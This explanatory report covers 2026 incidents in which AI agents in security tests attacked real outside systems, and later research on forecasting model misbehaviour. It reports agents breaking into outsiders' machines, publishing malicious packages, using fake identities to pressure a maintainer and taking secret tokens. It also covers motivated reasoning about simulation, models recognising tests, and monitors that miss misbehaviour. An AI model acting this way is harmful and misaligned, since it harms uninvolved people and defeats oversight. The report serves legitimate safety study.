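Such an experiment would need about 400 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sabotage rates of 50% and 60%. The Gemini 3.1 Pro groups had 12 and 8 runs. Detecting a rare behaviour that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 24,000 runs in each group. A small study that finds no effect may therefore have missed a difference that matters to a company whose agents run millions of tasks.

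Even a large experiment might not make an agent as sure that its situation is real as it would be in production. An agent that thinks a situation is probably real may behave more cautiously than one that has seen months of genuine work and has no doubt. Developers can check for this by comparing their predictions with what the agent later does in production. They also need to study agents that mistake real systems for simulations, because agents acted on that belief in several 2026 incidents.

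## What did agents do when a test was connected to real systems?

In 2026, agents taking security tests attacked real companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests. Most of the agents wrote that their targets were simulated or part of the exercise. A simulation belief is a model's stated view that the systems it is acting on are not real. Researchers can read such statements, but determining whether they explain what the model did is much harder.

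### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents and found three among 141,006 test runs. It describes them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). A later Anthropic report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), adds a fourth that the first search had missed.

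In each case, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in the prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Anthropic also didn't specify in the prompts which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic ran the models without the cyber safeguards that come with its products.

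| Model | What led it to outsiders | Effect on real systems | How it ended |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable and couldn't end the task | It gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | The run used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the invented one | It copied user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
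| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software registry | 15 outside systems installed its malicious package, and it entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The test automatically shut down its target | It broke into an outside company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The Opus 4.7 row describes the most aggressive of that model's four runs. All four attacked the same company.

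Anthropic is most concerned about the Mythos 5 run. The model took almost 1,900 actions, most of them aimed at getting its package onto PyPI, the registry that supplies most Python software. At one point it looked for money to get past an obstacle. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation, but one leaked credentials, which the model then used.

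The early version of Opus 4.6 determined that it could no longer complete its task and tried to abort. The command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to stop seven more times but also kept looking for the flag, which led it to the outsider's machine.

In three of the four incidents, the agent turned to outside organisations' systems after the intended route had failed. Similarly, the longer agents worked on an ExploitGym task without solving it, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

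### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been misled about their surroundings, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that an agent has left the exercise.

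In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. After studying the first three incidents in more depth, it attributed them to two faults in the models:

- Biased reasoning: the model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is already doing.
- Recklessness: the model keeps trying to finish its task even when this could cause harm.

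Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier models. It found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

The two explanations are compatible. The open connection explains how the models could reach outsiders, and the September assessment concerns what they did once they could. To study this behaviour, Anthropic read the models' written reasoning and questioned them at different points in the recorded sessions. It also used resampling: restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded session, sometimes with edited evidence, to see what it does next.

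### How Mythos 5 read the signs

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated the output as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

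This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies were asked a direct question, while the original model gave its views without being asked. The copies also didn't see the earlier session, in which Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, and a model has some reason to trust its instructions.

But that trust should fade as contrary signs build up. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that it is in a simulation, then sees independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven such signs multiply the odds that it is on the real internet by 2⁷, or 128, which makes the real internet more likely than a simulation.

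Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely over the session to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether they might. Soon after the model settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The share dropped to around 15% within about 200 actions and was near zero when the model published the package.

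Other answers also seemed to depend on more than the evidence. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted possible harm, they asked why it was continuing. It took the admission back in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

Resampling provides stronger evidence because the researchers could change one detail and keep the rest of the session. Just before the model settled on its plan, they added signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Weakening the model's belief that it was in a simulation made no clear difference to its actions, so at this point that belief wasn't what kept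 the attack going.

Telling the model plainly that it was contacting a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it still looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Reminders about scope worked only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a message limiting it to the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the message. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started. An instruction at the beginning of a run of nearly 1,900 actions may therefore have little influence by the end.

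Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model hadn't written down. Tools that translate the model's internal state into words gave a sign that it thought its surroundings were real in 19% of the 234 actions where it had called them simulated. These tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### Permission mattered more than reality to Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real company's website. When researchers questioned it during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It usually guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.

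The researchers restarted the model at the point where it found the company and varied what it saw:

| What the model saw | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Any action |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The original session | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record of a years-old real business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
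| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the target was real barely changed what the model did, which is unsurprising because the model already accepted that the target was real. Signs that it lacked permission had a large effect and almost eliminated the more serious actions.

But the model raised the question of permission on its own in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had.

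Opus 4.7 assumed it was allowed to use whatever it could reach. An ordinary coding agent that finds a working password outside a test could make the same mistake, because the mistake doesn't depend on believing that the environment is simulated.

### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. It based this on a single run in which the research model, its latest at the time, stopped without prompting once it recognised a real company. When researchers restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays.

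The model might still have stopped later. If it had the same independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if a model that carries on once is likely to keep doing so, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

This model's behaviour did depend on whether it believed it was in a simulation. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real.

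The model's reasoning towards the wrong conclusion also seemed biased. After losing its target, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was in a complete replica. It judged that 31% of the evidence from that period pointed to the real internet, while a separate copy of the model that saw each item on its own put the figure at 66%. When questioned afterwards, the model always admitted at least some bias, but Mythos 5 often didn't.

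The researchers also told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the test had made it impossible. In every replay from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns. A working way to quit might have prevented this incident and the one in which the early Opus 4.6 tried to abort. It would also be easy to add, though a model that can quit freely may give up on tasks that are merely hard.

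### Replicating the behaviour in a simulation

A handful of runs is too few to estimate how often a model behaves this way, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one, the agent gets a faulty capture-the-flag exercise that it can solve only by going outside the exercise's scope. Anthropic counted runs in which the agent committed at least one severely harmful act, such as planting malicious software, faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

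Another set of scenarios uses ordinary coding tasks unrelated to security, such as software engineering and machine learning. The agent can't finish them without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Attempted boundary crossing in coding tasks |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
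| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models. That is clearly true in the security exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in the coding tasks. Anthropic also stresses how much Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have improved on Mythos 5, but in the security exercise their rates are slightly higher than those of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The coding tasks show a much clearer improvement across generations. A model's rank therefore depends on the scenario, and Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order.

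None of these eight models attacked in a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating in training can lead to much worse conduct.

Anthropic gives several reasons not to read these figures as forecasts. The model running each test tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. The simulations may also contain signs that they are not real, such as messages from supposed people that read as if a model wrote them.

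Its most important caution is that the replication was a simulation, so a model that called it one was right. In every run with a severely harmful act, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its severely harmful runs, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but thought the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Attacking an invented company in an invented network harms nobody, so these runs alone can't show that a model would attack a real one.

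The July incidents make the excuse less convincing, because models also gave it when it was false. Anthropic argues that a model shouldn't treat aggressive actions as acceptable in a simulation if it can't reliably tell whether it is in one.

### Why Mythos 5 was worse

Anthropic didn't find a single cause. It suspects that models may lean towards thinking they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training tasks are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. This became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently.

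Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably contributed. It had trained one version with tasks that reward an agent for accepting that it can't finish, and another without them. It released the second, which employees found more usable and which differed only slightly from the first in safety tests. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, while the released model averaged about 4.1.

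### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in late July, though this time the open connection was deliberate. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, explains that AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

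The institute ran 122 attempts at its security exercises with seven models. In 10 of those attempts, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, and the institute counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

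Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

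The institute's monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. They found no real-world harm from the tests. The sandbox around the institute's own systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. But the institute admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

The task instructions were partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's scope, but agents also acted this way in runs where they had everything they needed. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet.

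Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and the label fits the institute's finding that they were trying to complete their assigned task.

### What the institute's follow-up found

Anthropic and the institute shared their findings on the incident with each other, then published separate studies in October 2026. The institute's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), followed as a preprint in November. It reconstructs the attack in a simulation with no internet access.

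The researchers edited the summary that the harness gives an agent after condensing a long session. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. After about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also had a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

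Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file that gives instructions to AI coding tools, though many human developers use such tools. Sometimes it argued that the date, 2026, must be fake. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Random mistakes would have supported both conclusions, so this is good evidence of what they call motivated reasoning.

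They then ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't try, they mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where an attack is easier. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

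*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than either of the older OpenAI models. This result is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up.

The newest Claude models had low rates, but they often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising this kind of test.

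Suspicion may therefore have made GPT-6 Astra look too dangerous in this test and the newest Claude models look too safe.

### Similar cases at other developers

OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had also attacked a real website in an exercise built by Irregular. The invented target's name matched a real domain, and the test was connected to the internet by mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Meta's August disclosure about an outside company's security test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model, and a September report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

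### Is there a base rate?

In July, Anthropic reported six runs out of the 141,006 it had searched, or about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how likely Claude is to attack an outsider when it has an internet connection. Anthropic searched runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but it hasn't said how many had a live connection, and most of its security tests have none. In runs without a connection, Claude couldn't have attacked an outsider, whatever it was inclined to do.

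The rate among runs with a connection would be one in 2,350 if only a tenth of the runs had one, or one in 235 if only a hundredth did. Even the connected runs differ in how long they lasted and whether the intended target was working.

The six runs also aren't independent. Four came from one exercise and attacked the same company because of the same coincidence of names. The seventh run, from January, doesn't belong in this calculation because the first search didn't cover it.

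The number of incidents was also uncertain, since one had been missed. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. It flagged 9.2 million for a model to examine more closely and found no further incidents as serious as the four. This makes it less likely that the transcripts contain many more such cases. But dividing by 481 million would give no better an incident rate, because a huge number of those sessions offered no chance to do this kind of harm.

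The UK institute's figures are more useful because every agent had internet access. If these were independent runs, Mythos 5's 9 out of 43 would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 11% to 35% in those exercises. But the runs weren't fully independent, because later agents used what earlier ones had left online. Anthropic counted only break-ins, while the institute also counted less serious actions, so the two rates measure different things.

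Neither rate can be applied to production, because the institute had told its agents to attack something, switched off their safeguards and, in some runs, made the task look impossible.

### Which conclusions carry over to production?

Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release tests had led it to expect misconduct this serious. It had never tried a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so a clean result was weak evidence of how a model would behave in one.

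Bad behaviour carried over to real systems more readily. The models treated real systems as they might have treated simulated ones, because they either thought the systems were simulated or assumed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. This is sound advice for finding out what a model might do. It doesn't justify using the rate of bad behaviour in simulations to predict the rate on real systems, because Mythos 5 and the research model both held back when the researchers made it unmistakable that a target was real.

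How much the simulated rate overstates the danger depends partly on how often a model mistakes production for a simulation. OpenAI has reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. At that rate, agents handling 100,000 tasks a day would suspect a simulation in about 760 of them. Most of those 760 would probably offer no opportunity for serious harm.

The replications also show that rates of harmful behaviour carry over poorly, even between simulations. Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of Anthropic's security exercises but tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of the institute's. The two teams counted different acts, which explains some of the gap. Both teams found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they tested, and it also took the most unauthorised actions in the institute's real incident. But the researchers designed their simulations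 after seeing what Mythos 5 had done, so this agreement is not a successful prediction.

Critics doubt that the incidents reveal much about the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that they are "a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures", since one supplier built all four exercises. The shared supplier explains why several developers had the same kind of accident in the same few months, but not why signs that access was forbidden changed Opus 4.7's behaviour so much. It also doesn't explain the UK incident, which happened on the institute's own systems with an intentional connection.

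The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models are. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, and it relied heavily on them to grade the results. But its second account is more damaging than its first, and a government institute independently found the same bias in the same model. Both organisations have agreed to share their records with METR for an outside review.

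Anthropic itself raised a stronger objection in July. An agent told to attack a simulated network will naturally expect whatever it finds to be simulated. Few production agents get such an instruction, and Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use. The coding replications give some reason to doubt this, because several models tried to cross a boundary in about half of the runs or more without being told to attack anything. However, those tasks were designed to be impossible, and nobody has measured how often production agents face tasks they can't finish within their limits.

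## How well can behaviour in production be predicted before release?

A company with millions of users can estimate what they will ask its next model from records of what they asked the last one. OpenAI's deployment simulation gives those real conversations to an unreleased model and counts how often it misbehaves, to forecast how often it will do so after release. OpenAI later checked some of these forecasts directly against what the models did in production. They were fairly accurate for ChatGPT, but there is much less evidence for coding agents.

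### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
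4. A grading model checks each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast for it.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form. If the researchers pick the third question, they give GPT-5.4 all three questions and GPT-5.2's first two answers, and GPT-5.4 writes its own third answer. The simulation stops there, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

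The researchers measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller:

error = max(forecast ÷ real rate, real rate ÷ forecast)

The score is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both score 1.5. A ratio suits this problem because the rates differ so much. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the grader found about 4 replies per 100,000 that gave unsafe help with self-harm, and 322 that presented as true something the model's own reasoning indicated was false. The researchers add half a case to every count to avoid dividing by zero.

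### How the ChatGPT forecasts did

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were about harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were about dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

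They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses adversarial prompts, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only nine of the harmful-content categories. In those categories, the rate of harmful content changed by at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the adversarial prompts 7 (54%). Across all the tracked categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

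Part of the gap comes from extremism, where the adversarial test found no failures in any model, so a developer couldn't use it to predict whether the problem would grow or shrink. This accounted for three of the test's six misses. On the other ten changes, it was right seven times and the simulation nine times, a difference that could be luck with so few cases.

The predicted rates were also reasonably close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of category and release, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are always far more common than others, and a forecast can get a high correlation just by telling common problems from rare ones.

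### The guess that nothing will change

A developer could also make a forecast without running a simulation, by assuming that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. The table compares this forecast with the simulation's for five of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour categories, chosen to show both successes and failures. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate | Simulation | Error | No-change guess | Error |
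| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 1.0 | 65.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 1.6 | 17.9 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 1.7 | 56.0 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 2.5 | 267.7 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 21 | 11.0 | 3.2 |

Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat the no-change guess on a statistical score averaged over all 20 categories, but it did not. Although it scored better in 11 categories, its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed those gains.

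The no-change guess is hard to beat when rates change little. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of the 9 where it changed less. OpenAI considers large changes the most important to predict correctly, and guessing no change can never predict one. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it can't rely on the simulation only for those.

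The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. This kept the topics and users the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. For the largest errors, the environment accounted for most of the difference. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

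OpenAI filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, but they didn't clearly beat either rival method. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The researchers therefore couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to those results, but the forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts were entirely retrospective.

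Rates in production also change after release, so a forecast that is right for one fortnight may be wrong for the next. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, though OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this.

The search for unknown problems has had one success. The automated audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before release. But the researchers ran the audit after release, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would catch the next unknown problem.

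### Can models tell a simulated deployment from a real one?

A model can very easily recognise ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many tests were recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

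GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. In its reasoning, the model also sometimes wrote, unprompted, that someone was testing its alignment. This happened in 0.018% of real conversations and at close to the same rate in simulated ones, but in 1.2 to 26.8% of the runs in two groups of alignment tests.

This removes most of the distortion caused by a model being more suspicious in tests than in production, because a real person wrote every user message. But a coding agent also reads the output of its tools, which a simulation has to produce.

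### Simulating a coding agent's tools

An agent's next action depends on files, services and databases that have usually changed since the original session. Rebuilding all of them is often impossible, and connecting an unreleased model to the live versions would be dangerous.

OpenAI's answer is a tool simulator, a second model that writes what each tool would have returned. If the agent asks to delete a cloud database, the simulator writes a plausible confirmation and nothing gets deleted. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. They kept each session up to the last user message and let GPT-5.5 do the rest of the work. The simulator had four aids:

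- The original session. If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary failure.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container. The simulator can run the project's tests there and report the real output.
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions, which shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
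- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of a session and had it pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where 50% would mean it could not distinguish the two. By contrast, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that newer models could still easily identify invented coding scenarios, even in real harnesses.

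The 49.5% figure may make the simulator look slightly better than it is. The researchers improved the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the simulator's output may be tuned to this particular judge. The figure is also an average, so it gives little information about unusual sessions. The original session helps most when the new agent does roughly what the old one did. If the new agent logs in with an administrator's password that the old one never used, the simulator has no record of what would have happened next. Its output may therefore be least reliable when the agent does something dangerous.

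### What OpenAI has forecast for agents

OpenAI has used this method for three recent models. Its graders rate misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Severity 4 means the action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

| New model | Simulated ending judged real | Actions at severity 3 or above |
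| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5% | 0.01%, the same as GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | More often than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 0.063%, compared with 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Realism was lower for the later models, but the judge for those was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at spotting a simulation.

Rates in different rows aren't comparable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest rate in OpenAI's chart for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 0.25% of employees' coding tasks. A few months later, the same model's rate in the simulation for GPT-6 Astra was about half that. OpenAI had since changed the tasks and raised the number of categories it tracked from 6 to 11. OpenAI therefore runs the old and new models on the same tasks and relies on the difference between their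 rates, since the simulation has the same flaws for both.

OpenAI (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 tasks. Flags at severity 3 or above fell by 53%, from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for GPT-6 Astra. If the flags are independent, the true fall could be from about 30% to 70%. In one flagged case, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the agent took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the agent rewrote a script that allowed deployment only from the project's main branch. Despite the overall fall in flags, GPT-6 Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

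There are two reasons to be cautious about the fall. First, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI found a similar fall, of about 57%, after excluding tasks where either model voiced this awareness, but that doesn't rule out cases where a model suspected a test without saying so. Second, OpenAI relies on a model's written reasoning to judge whether an action was misaligned, and its other tests found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Some of the fall could therefore be due to the monitor failing to recognise misbehaviour.

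### How far OpenAI has checked the agent forecasts

The ChatGPT study compared forecasts with real rates in 20 categories. Williams and colleagues tested agents in a more limited way, by running GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. The simulated rates were just about within the margin of error. This result supports the tool simulator, but the check wasn't a forecast because the model was already in use.

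The best evidence from an actual forecast comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation suggested that it would take severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of about the predicted size when it monitored employees' real use. However, some of the sessions in the simulation came from employees using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on an older model's sessions.

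OpenAI describes these results as a signal about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the agents differently. An employee's session may have unusual tools and permissions, and a customer may connect an agent to a production database that no OpenAI engineer would connect. The published comparisons therefore don't measure how accurate the predictions are for customers' coding agents.

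Old forecasts are also hard to check. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it couldn't fairly check its ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. A developer that improves its method has to keep a working copy of the old version to learn how accurate its published forecasts were.

Another limit is that the new agent takes over a session that another model began. If the old agent always asked before changing a server, the new one starts from a situation shaped by that caution. The new agent may also get different work after release. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

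### Failures too rare to appear

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. By the rule of three, the developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet a product with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures every day.

OpenAI says its ChatGPT simulation can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would notice a new kind only if that kind appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, finding nothing new therefore rules out only behaviours more common than about one in 35,000.

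Agent simulations are much smaller. GPT-6 Astra had no severity-4 flags in 54,218 tasks, which puts an upper bound on the rate of about one in 18,000 tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents handle 100,000 tasks a day could still see five or six severity-4 flags daily, even if the simulation matched production perfectly and the monitor missed nothing.

A developer can run more simulations of the situations where it expects failures. Suppose the one-in-ten-million failure happens only in conversations about deleting production data, which make up one in a thousand conversations. The failure rate within those conversations is then one in 10,000, so simulating 100,000 of them should produce about ten failures. The developer can divide the measured rate by a thousand to get the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions.

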